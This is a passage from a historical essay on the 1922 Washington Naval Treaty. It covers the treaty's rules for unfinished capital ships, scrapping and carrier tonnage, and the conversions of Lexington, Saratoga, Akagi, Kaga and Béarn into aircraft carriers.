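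Even so, the exception was small compared with what the treaty stopped. The American offer had listed 26 unfinished capital ships, including the four British contracts, and only Mutsu, Colorado and West Virginia were finished as battleships. Amery told Parliament that the United States, Britain and Japan would have 20, 22 and 10 capital ships of fighting value with the treaty, and 41, 23 and 23 without it. The figures without the treaty are right only if the governments would have paid for everything they had planned, which is doubtful given their finances. The treaty probably prevented fewer ships than Amery's figures imply, but the number would have to be very much smaller before allowing five battleships outweighed the benefit.

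The claims stopped at five partly because all the governments that could respond were negotiating together. Katō agreed to the American and British ships as part of the same deal, so Japan had no later grievance to justify demanding another ship. Each navy also had to give up particular old ships in return, and Hughes limited the new British ships to 35,000 tons each. If he had granted Mutsu first and left the other governments to decide their responses at home, they would probably have claimed more.

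The bargain looks worse for the British Treasury. The United States was paying to finish ships that were well advanced, while Britain had to pay the full price of two new battleships because of a dispute between Japan and the United States.

Whether keeping Mutsu saved the agreement depends on what Japan would have done without her. Navy General Board describes her retention as non-negotiable for Japan, but negotiators often say such things, and the Japanese government badly needed to cut its naval spending. Japan also won an American promise not to build new bases or fortifications on most US Pacific islands, with Hawaii the main exception, which made it much harder for an American fleet to operate near Japan. Katō might have accepted the ratio for that concession alone, but Hughes could not be sure. Refusing to let Japan keep Mutsu risked the collapse of the conference, while giving way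 meant the United States would keep two half-paid-for ships that its navy was glad to have.

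## What the treaty of February 1922 allowed to be finished, converted or destroyed

The treaty that the five powers signed on 6 February 1922 names the ships each navy would keep. These lists, printed in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), are the core of the rules for unfinished ships. The treaty contains no percentages of completion. The delegates had used those to argue about the ratio, and once they had agreed on the ratio and on the Mutsu bargain, they could list ships by name instead.

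Article II let each power keep the capital ships on its list. The United States, the British Empire and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, "built or building". The article also allowed the United States to finish two battleships and Britain to build two new ones. Japan's list included Mutsu without mentioning that some had called her unfinished.

With a closed list, nobody has to prove how complete a ship is. An owner gains nothing by showing that an unlisted hull is 90 per cent complete, or by laying a keel the week before signing. But negotiators can write such a list only if they can name every item they mean to spare. That was easy in 1922 because the five lists totalled 70 ships.

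The treaty does not define "building", which could have caused disputes over ships that existed only as contracts or plans. Article III fills most of that gap by requiring all five powers to abandon their capital-ship programmes. This ended Britain's four G3 battlecruisers and the eight ships that Japan had planned but not started, whether or not they counted as "building", since none of the twelve had a keel. The table shows how the two articles, with the carrier exception in Article IX, applied to the 26 unfinished ships in the American offer.

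| Navy | Unfinished ships in the offer | Could finish as battleships | Could convert into carriers | Had to scrap or cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 2 | up to 2 | at least 11 |
| Japan | 7 | 1 (Mutsu) | up to 2 | at least 4 |
| Britain | 4 | none | none, as no hull existed | 4 |

Salmond (1922), a delegate, told his government in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that the United States would eliminate thirty ships of 845,740 tons, fifteen of them unfinished. This tonnage was wrong because it was exactly the total in Hughes's November offer, which Salmond had apparently not adjusted for the two battleships the Americans were now going to finish.

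The General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the American navy, had wanted a much looser rule. According to an account published by Kansas State University, it proposed deciding which capital ships to complete largely by whether their keels had been laid. Building would have stopped when the American and British fleets reached 1,000,000 tons each and the Japanese fleet 600,000. The treaty's ceilings for replacement ships are 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The American, British and Japanese ratio is 10 to 10 to 6 in both schemes, so governments could have agreed on the same ratio and still finished most of the ships under construction.

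The treaty allowed a few pieces of unfinished work to continue. Britain could finish altering the armour of the battlecruiser Renown, work it had begun and then suspended. Article XII limited guns to 8 inches on smaller warships "hereafter laid down", so a cruiser already laid down could keep the guns in its design.

### The French exception that nobody had to write

Article II requires only the United States, the British Empire and Japan to dispose of capital ships. France had unfinished capital ships too, the five battleships of the Normandie class, which it had begun before the war. The U.S. Naval Institute reported in June 1922 that a new French building programme would scrap them as hopelessly out of date, except Béarn, which would become a seaplane carrier. The report also said Béarn was nearly complete at the armistice of 1918, which is doubtful because she was not launched until 1920.

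France, like the other signatories, had to abandon its battleship programme under Article III. But Article XIII bars only ships "designated in the present Treaty to be scrapped" from being turned back into warships, and Béarn was not one of them. France could therefore convert her without the special permission that the Americans and Japanese needed, if she stayed within the ordinary limits for carriers.

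### What a navy had to do to scrap a ship

The treaty gave owners three main ways to scrap a ship: sink her permanently, break her up, or turn her into a target. Breaking her up required destroying or removing the machinery, boilers and armour, and all deck, side and bottom plating. A navy could keep only one capital ship as a target at a time.

The work had two stages. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, the owner had to make the ship incapable of further warlike service. This meant taking out or destroying:

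- the guns and the revolving parts of the turrets, with the machinery that worked them
- fire-control instruments and rangefinders
- ammunition, mines, torpedoes and torpedo tubes
- wireless equipment
- aircraft platforms
- either the conning tower (the armoured command post) and all side armour, or all the main engines

The owner then had to finish the scrapping within eighteen months of entry into force.

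These rules suit a finished battleship better than a hull still on the slip. A battlecruiser without guns, belt armour or engines already met most of the six-month standard, so its owner had much less to do before the final deadline than the owner of a nearly complete battleship.

The treaty also let a navy keep valuable parts. The navy had to remove the guns from a ship it was scrapping but did not have to melt them down, and the treaty did not mention guns still in the factory. The delegates had also dropped Hughes's proposed ban on making parts in advance, so a government could legally store the heavy guns of ships it was breaking up.

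Old ships due to be replaced by new ones followed a different timetable. The owner had to start disabling the old ship no later than the day the new one was complete, finish within six months and complete the scrapping within eighteen. This gave owners a reason to leave the new ship slightly unfinished and keep both, so the treaty also required work on the old ship to start within four years of the new ship's keel-laying, even if the new ship was late. Under this rule, Britain had to start disabling four old battleships by the end of 1926, before their replacements, Nelson and Rodney, entered service.

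Salmond reports that the United States, Britain and Japan could each keep two condemned ships for non-combatant purposes, besides the target ship, so long as they were permanently unfit to fight. France and Italy could each keep two old battleships as gunnery or torpedo schools from 1931.

These survivors give Article XIII much of its practical importance, because a navy cannot rearm a ship it has sunk or cut up. The ban applied even in wartime. Article XXII let a power at war suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended, after notifying the others. It could then start building battleships again, but it still could not turn its condemned ships back into warships.

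### How much carrier tonnage each navy received

On 30 December the naval committee raised the carrier allowances in Hughes's November plan, which had given the United States and Britain 80,000 tons each. The Press Association's *Arms of France* reports that each delegation based its case on the number of ships it wanted. Italy's representative said that his country's share would allow only one carrier, and that it needed two to have one always in commission. He asked for 54,000 tons, on condition that no other Mediterranean power received more. Admiral de Bon of France wanted three ships of 20,000 tons, two for European waters and one for the colonies. Admiral Katō asked for three totalling 81,000 tons.

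The delegates settled on the aircraft carrier limits that became Article VII: 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. The Australian Press Association's *Washington Conference* describes the American and British shares as five ships each, but the treaty doesn't limit the number of ships.

Hughes remarked that the requests reflected the capital-ship ratio. That was true of Japan, which got 60 per cent of the American tonnage in both carriers and capital ships. France and Italy each got 44 per cent of the American carrier tonnage but only 33 per cent of the capital-ship tonnage.

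An ordinary carrier could not exceed 27,000 tons, so the allowances of 135,000 and 81,000 tons were enough for exactly five and three carriers of that size. No carrier could have guns larger than 8 inches. An ordinary carrier with any guns larger than 6 inches could have at most ten guns, not counting anti-aircraft guns and guns of 5 inches or less.

The treaty's definition of a carrier prevented a navy from adding a flight deck to a battleship and calling it a carrier. A carrier had to displace more than 10,000 tons, be designed for "the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft", and allow aircraft to take off and land. It also could not be designed to carry guns beyond the treaty's limits for carriers. A large ship that failed these tests counted as a capital ship, because that term covered any later warship, other than a carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger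 than 8 inches.

The same definition excluded small carriers. William Bridgeman, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told Parliament that the total carrier tonnage covered only vessels above 10,000 tons (Hansard, 1928). Japan soon designed the carrier Ryūjō to stay below that weight.

Some Americans saw the new allowances as expansion. When the Senate debated the treaty on 29 March 1922, Senator John Sharp Williams read out a magazine passage claiming that the country would lose 4,000 tons of capital ships and gain 135,000 tons of carriers. The passage, printed in the Congressional Record (1922), compared the treaty navy with the existing one and left out the unfinished ships. According to the passage, the treaty navy would cost about $50 million a year more than the existing fleet, but $120 million less than the fleet the country would otherwise have built. The comparison is fair but incomplete,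 because 135,000 tons was a ceiling and the treaty did not oblige Congress to pay for any carriers.

### Why early carriers were easy to replace

Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told the committee on 30 December that carriers were still experimental. Under the normal rule, a navy could replace a carrier only when it was twenty years old, though it could lay the replacement's keel after seventeen. A navy with a few poorly designed early carriers would have had to count them against its allowance for most of those twenty years.

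Article VIII treated all carrier tonnage "in existence or building on November 12, 1921" as experimental. A navy could replace those ships at any age, so long as it stayed within its total tonnage limit for carriers. The date had already passed when the delegates agreed on it, so no navy could start a cheap carrier afterwards and claim the same right to replace it early.

The article did not cover the large carriers that the Americans and Japanese would convert from battlecruisers, because those ships were still battlecruisers on 12 November. Each would count against its navy's allowance for twenty years, or for as long as the treaty lasted, unless it was lost. A navy that used its allowance on converted hulls therefore took a long-term risk on ships whose basic shape had been designed for another purpose.

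### The exception for two larger carriers

Article IX lets each power build up to two carriers of as much as 33,000 tons each, within its total allowance. "In order to effect economy", the power may build them from any two ships, finished or under construction, that it would otherwise have to scrap.

The 33,000-ton limit applied to new carriers as well as converted hulls, though accounts often describe it as a rule for conversions. A navy could have built two new carriers of that size. It could not convert a third condemned hull, even into a small carrier, because Article XIII allowed no conversions except those in Article IX.

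Larger carriers could also mount only eight guns instead of ten if any gun was larger than 6 inches, again not counting lighter and anti-aircraft guns. An American battlecruiser designed for eight 16-inch guns could thus become a carrier with eight 8-inch guns.

Two ships of 33,000 tons come to 66,000 tons, which took up very different shares of the national allowances.

| Power | Carrier allowance (tons) | Share used by two ships of 33,000 tons | Left over (tons) |
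|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 | 49% | 69,000 |
| Britain | 135,000 | 49% | 69,000 |
| Japan | 81,000 | 81% | 15,000 |
| France | 60,000 | 110% | not possible |
| Italy | 60,000 | 110% | not possible |

After completing two carriers of 33,000 tons each, the United States could still build two of 27,000 tons, the ordinary maximum, and one of 15,000. Japan would have only 15,000 tons left. France or Italy could have built one carrier of 33,000 tons and one of 27,000, which would have used all of its 60,000 tons.

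There is little evidence that Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, proposed the exception, though he often gets the credit. He was in a position to do so, since he and a senior captain, William Pratt, had helped put together Hughes's "stop now" offer, according to the Kansas State University account. But the press summary of the meeting on 30 December mentions neither Roosevelt nor a 33,000-ton ship, and it gives 27,000 tons as the maximum. The committee left the remaining technical matters to experts, so the exception probably entered the draft in January.

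Before the conference, the US Navy already wanted a carrier far larger than the 27,000 tons the treaty would generally allow. In May 1921, six months before the conference opened, American designers had drawn one of 39,000 tons with sixteen 6-inch guns and a speed of 34 knots, according to Shipscribe, a catalogue of ship plans. The Navy also had six battlecruisers under construction that it was about to lose. On 17 February 1922, eleven days after the treaty was signed, the General Board issued its requirements for a battlecruiser converted to a carrier, and the designers sent a plan to the Secretary of the Navy in April.

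The Naval Historical Center gives that plan's displacement as 38,830 tons by the Navy's normal measure and 33,000 by the treaty's. The treaty's standard displacement excluded fuel, while the Navy's normal displacement included part of it. If the 39,000 tons of the May 1921 design was also a normal figure, that ship would have displaced about 33,100 tons by the treaty's measure. The 33,000-ton limit may have come from this design, though the match could be a coincidence.

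Article IX expressly allows battleship and battlecruiser hulls to be converted into carriers and gives saving money as the reason. This is hard to reconcile with a U.S. Navy history that calls the conversions a "perhaps unintended consequence" of the treaty. The delegates knew that some of the hulls would survive, though they may well have failed to foresee how important carriers would become.

The exception for conversions did not add to any navy's total tonnage, so it is easier to defend than a general right to finish ships already begun. Each converted hull left a category in which it was forbidden and counted against the tonnage limit of another. But the exception was most useful to a navy with large, fast hulls at an early stage of building. The United States had six battlecruisers to choose from and Japan had four. Britain had the same right but no new hulls, so it would have had to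 convert an old ship.

More broadly, Salmond regretted that the conference had restricted battleships but set no limit on the aircraft that might attack them. He called aircraft "a growing danger to ships-of-war". The carrier ceilings indirectly limited how many aircraft a fleet could take to sea, but they did not limit aircraft based on land.

### Warships for foreign buyers

The treaty was milder than Hughes's plan, which would have banned all warship building for foreign buyers. Under Article XV, yards could build warships for countries outside the treaty, but only within the size and gun limits that applied to the treaty powers. The 33,000-ton exception for carriers did not apply to these exports, which were limited to 27,000 tons.

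Article XVI required each treaty power to tell the others when a yard in its territory signed a contract to build a warship for a country outside the treaty, and when the yard laid the keel. The government also had to supply the ship's tonnage and dimensions. The other powers would therefore learn of a foreign order before construction began.

Article XVII barred a country that went to war from taking for its own navy any warship its yards were still building for another country or had not yet delivered. Britain had done this in 1914 with the Ottoman battleship that became Erin. Without this rule, a power could have encouraged foreign orders in peacetime and treated them as a reserve fleet. A power at war could suspend the rest of the treaty, but not this article or the ban on rearming condemned ships.

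Article XVIII kept Hughes's ban on transferring warships to foreign navies. Article XIV banned peacetime preparations to arm merchant ships, except for strengthening their decks to take guns of up to 6 inches. Katō had warned the committee that limits on cruisers would need to take account of large, fast liners.

### Three dates and the gap between them

The treaty uses three different dates, and an unfinished ship's position depends on which one applies.

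| Date | Event | What the treaty measures from it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 1921 | Hughes's offer | The ten-year ban on new capital-ship keels, and the test for experimental carriers |
| 6 February 1922 | Signature | The freeze on bases and fortifications in the Pacific |
| 17 August 1923 | Entry into force | The duty to dispose of unlisted ships, the six- and eighteen-month scrapping deadlines, and the eight years before a review conference |

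The treaty set the end of the building holiday at 12 November 1931, however long ratification took. The holiday did not cover Britain's two new battleships or the ships that France and Italy could lay down from 1927. The scrapping deadlines, by contrast, moved back a month for every month that ratification was delayed. They eventually fell on 17 February 1924 for disabling a ship and 17 February 1925 for completing its scrapping.

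None of this was legally binding until August 1923, more than eighteen months after the signing, because the treaty took effect only when all five powers had deposited their ratifications. According to the American print of the treaty, the Senate approved it on 29 March 1922, but President Harding did not ratify it until 9 June 1923.

The earlier dates still protected the agreement before it took effect. A power that fortified a Pacific island in 1922 would not have broken any treaty then in force, but it would have been in breach once the freeze on fortifications began, because the freeze was based on conditions on the day of signing.

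The ban on selling warships had no such earlier date, so a navy could have sold a condemned ship before the ban applied. The delegates noticed this, and the conference documents collected by the U.S. Naval War College (1921) include a separate resolution on selling ships before ratification.

The delay in ratification made it risky to scrap unfinished ships early. If any of the five powers had refused to ratify, the treaty would have failed for all of them, and a navy that had cut up its hulls could not have got them back. Stopping work was safer because a yard could start again. The yard building the American battleship Washington stopped work two days after the signing. Britain went ahead with Nelson and Rodney eight months before the treaty took effect, and kept them within the treaty's 35,000-ton limit.

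## Turning battlecruiser hulls into aircraft carriers, 1922 to 1928

The US Navy started asking Congress for converted carriers long before the treaty took effect. The House Committee on Naval Affairs' *Statement of Hon. Theodore Roosevelt, Assistant Secretary of the Navy* (1922) records a hearing on 20 and 21 February 1922, two weeks after the signing, at which Roosevelt and six officers discussed converting two battlecruisers. In a photograph taken on 8 March and published by NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command, two admirals hold a model of the battlecruiser, with a model of the carrier in front of them and three congressmen behind. Congress authorised the conversions on 1 July.

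The idea of converting battlecruisers into carriers predated the conference. *Lexington (1920 design)*, an entry in an online catalogue of warships, reports studies of such conversions early in 1921 and takes them as a sign that the Navy already thought the battlecruisers were becoming obsolete. That may read too much into the studies, since design offices study many ships that nobody intends to build.

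Four countries turned big-gun ships into carriers between 1922 and 1928. Only the United States and Japan needed Article IX, which let a power convert two ships it would otherwise have had to scrap.

| Ships | Begun as | State before conversion | Listed tonnage | In service as carriers | Needed Article IX? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexington and Saratoga (US) | Battlecruisers | About one-third complete | 33,000 each | Late 1927 | Yes |
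| Akagi (Japan) | Battlecruiser | About one-third of her budget spent | 26,900 | March 1927 | Yes |
| Kaga (Japan) | Battleship | Afloat but unfinished | 26,900 | 1928, with the fleet from 1929 | Yes |
| Béarn (France) | Battleship | Afloat, without engines or belt armour | 22,146 | December 1927 | No |
| Courageous and Glorious (Britain) | Large light cruisers | Finished ships | 18,600 each | Still converting in March 1927 | No |

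### Why the Americans chose Lexington and Saratoga

The United States had six battlecruisers to choose from. Warship Projects' *Washington Cherry Trees I./ Part 3* (2017) explains that the Navy took the two closest to completion, to save time, money and material. The Navy could save more by using material already gathered for *Ranger*, the least complete of the six.

Selecting the hulls by keel date would have produced a different pair. Yards laid down Constellation, Constitution and United States several months before Lexington, but Lexington was closer to completion than any of them when work stopped on 8 February 1922.

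Even so, Lexington and Saratoga were only about one-third complete, according to the Senate Committee on Naval Affairs' *Increase in Limit of Cost of Naval Vessels* (1927). The Navy had signed their contracts nearly five years earlier, before the wartime delay and the redesign.

### What the American conversions cost

Early estimates put a new carrier at $27.1 million and the conversion of one of the battlecruisers at $22.4 million, so conversion would save $4.7 million a ship, or about 17 per cent. This comparison leaves out the $6.7 million that the Navy had already spent on the battlecruiser and could not recover by building a new carrier instead. Including it brought the total for a converted ship to $29.1 million, $2 million more than a new one.

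The finished carriers cost much more than estimated, about $45 million each. If that figure covers the same items as the estimate, the Navy spent about $38 million per ship after 1922, about 70 per cent more than it had expected.

Congress had set a legal limit on the cost of each ship, and it had to keep raising it:

- **1916:** $16.5 million, for the original battlecruiser
- **1917:** $19 million
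- **1919:** $23 million, partly because the redesigned ships were larger
- **1925:** $34 million, when the carriers were a little more than half complete
- **1927:** $40 million, the figure the Senate committee recommended

The limits of $23 million and $34 million included the money already spent on the ships as battlecruisers. It is therefore puzzling that Congress authorised the conversions in July 1922 under the old $23 million limit, when the estimates came to $29.1 million. The limit may have left out some items, such as guns and armour, which would also help explain why the final cost was about $5 million above the 1927 limit.

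The Senate Committee on Naval Affairs gave several reasons for the overrun. In 1922 the Navy had expected wages and prices to fall towards their pre-war level, but they rose. Some of the equipment for handling aircraft was experimental and cost more than planned. The committee attributed most of the latest increase to a shortage of other work in the shipyards. For long periods the carriers were the only important job in plants equipped for far more, so they bore a large share of each plant's overheads. The treaty probably contributed to this shortage, since it had cancelled most of the other big warships in American yards.

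The contracts made costs harder to control. The Navy wanted a fixed price, but the builders refused, partly because nobody knew exactly how much work a conversion would take. The Navy had little leverage because the hulls were already on two companies' slips, and no other yard could realistically bid for them. It therefore continued the battlecruiser contracts, under which it paid whatever the work cost plus a fee of $2 million per ship.

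The same wages and empty yards would have raised the cost of a new carrier too. But the Navy could have invited several yards to compete for the contract, and one of them might have accepted a fixed price. The expected saving of $4.7 million from conversion may well have disappeared, although nobody can check this because the Navy never ordered the new ship.

The Navy's recent conversion of a collier into its first carrier, Langley, had been a warning. She entered service in March 1922, fourteen months later than promised. *Carrier Evolution III*, a history of the American ships, quotes Commander Whiting on the expectation that converting her would be cheap: "That was a mistake, however." He said the same of the hope that it would be quick, though he still believed that she would cost less than any other ship the Navy might have chosen.

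Converting Lexington and Saratoga was slow too. The Navy changed their contracts in the autumn of 1922, and Saratoga entered service five years later, on 16 November 1927. By early 1927 the money was running out, and the Senate committee warned that work would stop unless Congress raised the spending limit again.

### What a converted hull gained and lost

Designers could compare the converted battlecruiser with a parallel design for a new carrier. The conversion had better torpedo protection and larger magazines for aircraft bombs. Its after lift, which carried aircraft between the hangar and the flight deck, was 28 feet further forward, so pilots had more room to land.

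She was also half a knot slower, carried less emergency fuel and had 16 per cent less hangar space. Her hull narrowed towards the stern, as a fast battlecruiser's would, which left a narrower runway for approaching pilots. The wide ducts that carried smoke up to the funnel limited the hangar's width to between 68 and 74 feet.

None of these losses was crippling. The hangar was still the largest enclosed space afloat when the ships were new, and each ship was designed to carry 78 aircraft. Both ships reached about 34.5 knots on trials in 1928, while Langley could make only 13.

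That speed came from the battlecruiser's engines. American companies had struggled to make geared turbines large enough for such a ship, so the Navy had chosen turbo-electric drive, in which steam turbines generate electricity and motors turn the propellers. The machinery was efficient and reliable but heavy.

The ships also carried heavy guns, because the Bureau of Construction and Repair, which designed the Navy's hulls, doubted that aircraft alone were enough armament. It put eight 8-inch guns, the most the treaty allowed on a carrier of this size, in turrets beside the flight deck. In theory the guns could fire to either side, but firing them across the deck would probably have damaged it.

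### How 36,000 tons fitted a 33,000-ton limit

The conversion plan of April 1922 put each ship at exactly 33,000 tons, the limit under Article IX, but the ships would actually displace nearly 36,000.

Warship Projects recounts that the Navy considered removing half the machinery, but this would have slowed the ships by about 7 knots, which the Navy found unacceptable. It turned instead to a clause in the treaty's replacement rules. To protect ships against air and submarine attack, the powers could "equip existing tonnage with bulge or blister or anti-air attack deck protection", as long as this added no more than 3,000 tons to each ship. (A bulge, or blister, is an extra compartment along the outside of the hull that absorbs the force of a torpedo.) The Americans applied this allowance to Lexington and Saratoga while they were still under construction, which raised the limit for each ship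 to 36,000 tons.

The first argument against the American reading is the wording of the clause, which covers "retained" ships that a navy has "reconstructed" and refers to "existing tonnage". All three expressions suggest a finished ship that returns to the yard some years later. The treaty also has a separate rule for ships completed after it took effect, which a navy had to rate at their full standard displacement. Bulges and deck armour fitted during construction would count towards that figure. On this view, a carrier completed in 1927 at 36,000 tons was 3,000 tons over the limit.

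The Americans had some arguments too. The clause mentions aircraft carriers as well as capital ships, the two hulls already existed when the powers signed, and a conversion is a kind of reconstruction. The strict reading would also have let the Navy complete each carrier at 33,000 tons, then send it back to the yard and add 3,000 tons of protection. That would have produced much the same ship for more money, and the delegates had allowed conversions in order to save money.

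The practical argument works only if bulges and deck protection really made up about 3,000 tons of the finished ship. The Navy seems to have turned to this justification only after the design exceeded the limit. According to Naval Gazing, designers found it impossible to make effective carriers of the two ships within 33,000 tons, and the Navy then took the position that the allowance applied.

The strict reading fits the text better, but the harm was limited because a carrier could legally have reached 36,000 tons later in its life, provided the United States did not claim the same allowance twice. The greater danger was that other governments would copy the argument. If "existing tonnage" could include any ship still under construction, Britain might have built Nelson and Rodney to 38,000 tons. The Americans could have answered that their two hulls, unlike the British pair, predated the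 treaty, but the clause makes no such distinction.

No other power successfully challenged the American reading. Naval Gazing reports that the Navy listed the ships at 33,000 tons "with an asterisk" for nearly their whole careers. Using that figure, the Senate committee counted 69,000 tons of the American carrier allowance as still unused in 1927, but at the ships' real displacement only 63,000 tons were left.

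### The earthquake at Yokosuka

Japan chose to convert the battlecruisers Akagi and Amagi, its two nearest to completion. When work stopped in February 1922, it had spent about ¥8 million of the ¥24.7 million budgeted to complete Akagi as a battlecruiser. The Diet, Japan's parliament, then approved another ¥90 million to finish both ships as carriers, or ¥45 million each, nearly twice Akagi's entire original budget.

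Accounts of Akagi usually give its final cost as ¥53 million, or about $36 million. This is exactly the ¥8 million already spent plus half the new grant, so it may be what Japan budgeted rather than what it paid. The same figure appears for Kaga, a different type of ship with a different history, which makes it even harder to trust as a record of spending.

On 1 September 1923, fifteen days after the treaty came into force, the Great Kantō earthquake struck the region around Tokyo. Amagi was on the slip at the Yokosuka navy yard, and the shock strained its hull so badly that repair was not worth the money.

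Japan replaced her with Kaga, a battleship due for scrapping that a Kobe yard had launched on 17 November 1921, five days after Hughes's opening speech. The Japanese ambassador, Hanihara, formally notified Hughes of the change, and newspapers carried the notice in early November 1923. The New Zealand Herald's *Japanese Navy* (1923) reports that Kaga would displace 26,900 tons when complete. The Otago Daily Times' *Washington Treaty* (1923) gives 26,000, probably by mistake, and its headline calls the substitution a "minor variation".

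The treaty made the swap easy. Article IX let a power convert "any two" ships that would otherwise go for scrap, and it did not name the ships, set a date for choosing them, or require anyone's consent. Kaga qualified as well as Amagi did. Japan abandoned Amagi long before she was a carrier, so it never had more than two conversions, though an objector could have argued that Kaga was a third choice.

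Another rule let a navy replace a capital ship or carrier lost by accident, but it would not have helped Japan in the same way because it allowed only "new construction", and Japan wanted to use a hull it already had. It was also unclear whether an unfinished carrier counted as a carrier under that rule.

Japan was lucky that the earthquake came in September 1923, when the scrapping deadlines were still months away and Kaga was intact. Eighteen months later, the last deadline would have passed and Japan would have had no condemned hull left to substitute. It would have had to build a new carrier or do without one.

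The Kure yard resumed work on Akagi in November 1923, on the 17th according to Navypedia and the 19th according to other accounts. She entered service in March 1927. Kaga took longer because designers had to draw new plans for a battleship hull and the Yokosuka yard had to repair earthquake damage. Work on her began in 1925, and she joined the fleet in November 1929.

Kaga was also the worse ship. Her top speed was 27.5 knots, compared with 32.5 for Akagi, and her flight deck was about 64 feet shorter. Long ducts carried her funnel smoke to the stern, where it interfered with landings and made nearby crew quarters almost uninhabitable. Several prominent naval architects had predicted that the ducts would not keep the smoke away from the deck.

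Both ships had three stacked flight decks, so that aircraft could take off from the hangars while others landed on the top deck. The middle deck was only about 15 metres long, too short for most aircraft even in the 1920s. Japan later removed the lower two decks from both ships and extended the top one.

### Japan's declared tonnages

Japan listed Akagi and Kaga at 26,900 tons each, 100 tons below the limit for an ordinary carrier, although Article IX would have allowed each of them 33,000. The lower figure gave Japan two advantages.

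Two ships of 26,900 tons left 27,200 tons of the national carrier allowance of 81,000, just enough for another carrier of the largest ordinary size. Two ships of 33,000 tons would have left only 15,000.

The other advantage was that Akagi and Kaga each carried ten 20-centimetre (7.9-inch) guns, two more than the treaty allowed on a carrier above 27,000 tons. This armament was legal only if the ships really displaced 27,000 tons or less.

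Akagi's true standard displacement was more than 30,000 tons, at least 3,100 above the declared figure. Kaga's is less certain, but she was probably well over 27,000 tons too, since published full-load figures for the two ships differ by only about 700 tons. If so, both ships broke the gun rule, even though their real size was within what Article IX allowed.

The Japanese and American understatements were similar in size, but the United States relied on a public legal argument and put a mark beside its number, while Japan gave a false number. Other governments knew about the American interpretation and could dispute it. To expose the Japanese figure, they would have needed good measurements of a foreign warship. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could report a false draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline) and hide perhaps 30 per cent extra weight before the cheating became obvious.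 At 30,000 tons, Akagi was only about 12 per cent over her declared figure.

The gap later grew. By June 1935 Japan had rebuilt Kaga with a longer flight deck, new engines and another bulge, and her standard displacement had risen to 38,200 tons. The treaty, which remained in force until the end of 1936, could have permitted at most 36,000 tons, even with the full 3,000-ton allowance.

### The French and British conversions

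France began Béarn as a battleship in January 1914. The war stopped work that August, when her hull was 8 to 10 per cent complete, and in 1920 the yard launched her mainly to clear the slip. The French navy then put a wooden platform on her lower deck, improvised arresting gear weighted with sandbags, and tried landing aircraft there.

In April 1922 the French navy chose Béarn over her four sisters because she was the least complete and would therefore be the cheapest to convert. The Americans had picked their two most complete ships, also to save money. Both choices could have been right, because the savings depend on how much of the existing work the new ship can use. A carrier can use a battlecruiser's bottom plating and engines, but the yard has to remove or alter heavy armour and the structures that support turrets. A battleship closer to completion may therefore have more work to undo.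 Béarn's sisters supplied her with parts, including the engines made for Normandie.

The August 1923 contract to convert Béarn was for 66.33 million francs. The ship entered service in December 1927 and at first operated only 18 aircraft. Its speed of 21.5 knots was much lower than that of the American and Japanese carriers. France completed no other carrier until after the Second World War.

The Royal Navy finished Courageous and Glorious during the war as "large light cruisers". They were fast and lightly armoured, and each carried four very large (15-inch) guns. In 1927 the US Senate Committee on Naval Affairs listed them as former cruisers under reconstruction, while it described Lexington and Saratoga as battlecruisers that the treaty allowed the US Navy to convert. The two British ships, at 18,600 tons each, were well within the ordinary carrier limit.

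Calling a ship with 15-inch guns a cruiser was convenient for Britain. The treaty's 8-inch test for a capital ship applied only to ships built later. If another power had insisted that these two were capital ships, they would not have been on the list of capital ships Britain could keep. Britain could still have converted them under Article IX, which it had not used for anything else.

### Did the exception weaken the limit?

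The limit on capital ships held. Lexington and Saratoga had nothing larger than 8-inch guns and could not have fought a battleship. It remains unclear whether Article IX gave the powers stronger carrier fleets than they would otherwise have had.

In the 1920s most naval officers expected carriers to support the battle fleet. Under Japanese plans, Akagi and Kaga would help the battleships win one decisive battle. The Senate committee wrote in 1927 that the value of aircraft in fleet actions could not be "definitely determined" until Lexington and Saratoga were in service. It wanted the ships partly to determine that value and to learn how to design a better carrier.

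Experience with the ships settled some of those questions. The US Navy used them to work out carrier tactics in annual exercises before the war and became convinced that large carriers were worth having. In the mid-1930s, though, some American experts still considered them too big and thought smaller ships could do the same work. Japanese planners changed their minds too, and from about 1932 they treated attacks on enemy carriers as equally important.

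All four ships mattered in the Second World War. Akagi and Kaga were two of the six Japanese carriers whose aircraft sank four American battleships at Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Japan lost both at Midway in June 1942, a month after the United States lost Lexington in the Coral Sea, the first battle between carriers. Saratoga survived the war, and her aircraft sank the Japanese carrier Ryūjō. By sparing hulls that would have made battlecruisers, the delegates had helped create carriers that were probably more dangerous than the battlecruisers would have been.

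That doesn't mean they should have refused. The treaty allowed purpose-built carriers within the same limits, so even without the condemned hulls the United States could have built two new ships of the same official size, with more hangar space. Compared with building new carriers, the conversions added only the 6,000 tons that the Americans gained from the 3,000-ton clause and whatever Japan concealed.

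This argument is convincing for Japan. Its navy had already decided to build two large, fast carriers after its small first one, Hōshō, so the hulls mainly gave it a head start. The argument is weaker for the United States, because Congress was slow to pay for ships that the treaty allowed. According to a wartime U.S. Senate document, senators debating the London naval treaty of 1930 heard how far the Navy had fallen below its permitted strength since 1922. The next American carrier, Ranger, was not finished until 1934. Without the half-built hulls, Congress might have waited years before buying anything as large as Lexington, and the Navy would have had less time to learn how to use such ships.

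The conversions also limited what the Navy could build next. They left 69,000 tons, enough for five ships of 13,800 tons each. The Navy wanted its next carrier to be exactly that size, and *Carrier Evolution IV* says the reasons were legal. Some naval aviators liked small carriers on their merits, but the Navy had become more interested in ships of about 20,000 tons before Congress authorised another carrier after Ranger.

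The London treaty, whose text is published in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, barred navies from fitting a landing deck to any capital ship in existence on 1 April 1930. A navy could therefore no longer keep a battleship on its list and also give her some of a carrier's abilities.

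## Stopped contracts, scrapped hulls and leftover guns

Nineteen of the 26 unfinished capital ships in Hughes's offer never entered service in any form. Eleven were American, four British and four Japanese. Stopping work on them left their governments with bills from suppliers and a large stock of finished parts.

### Eighteen months of waiting

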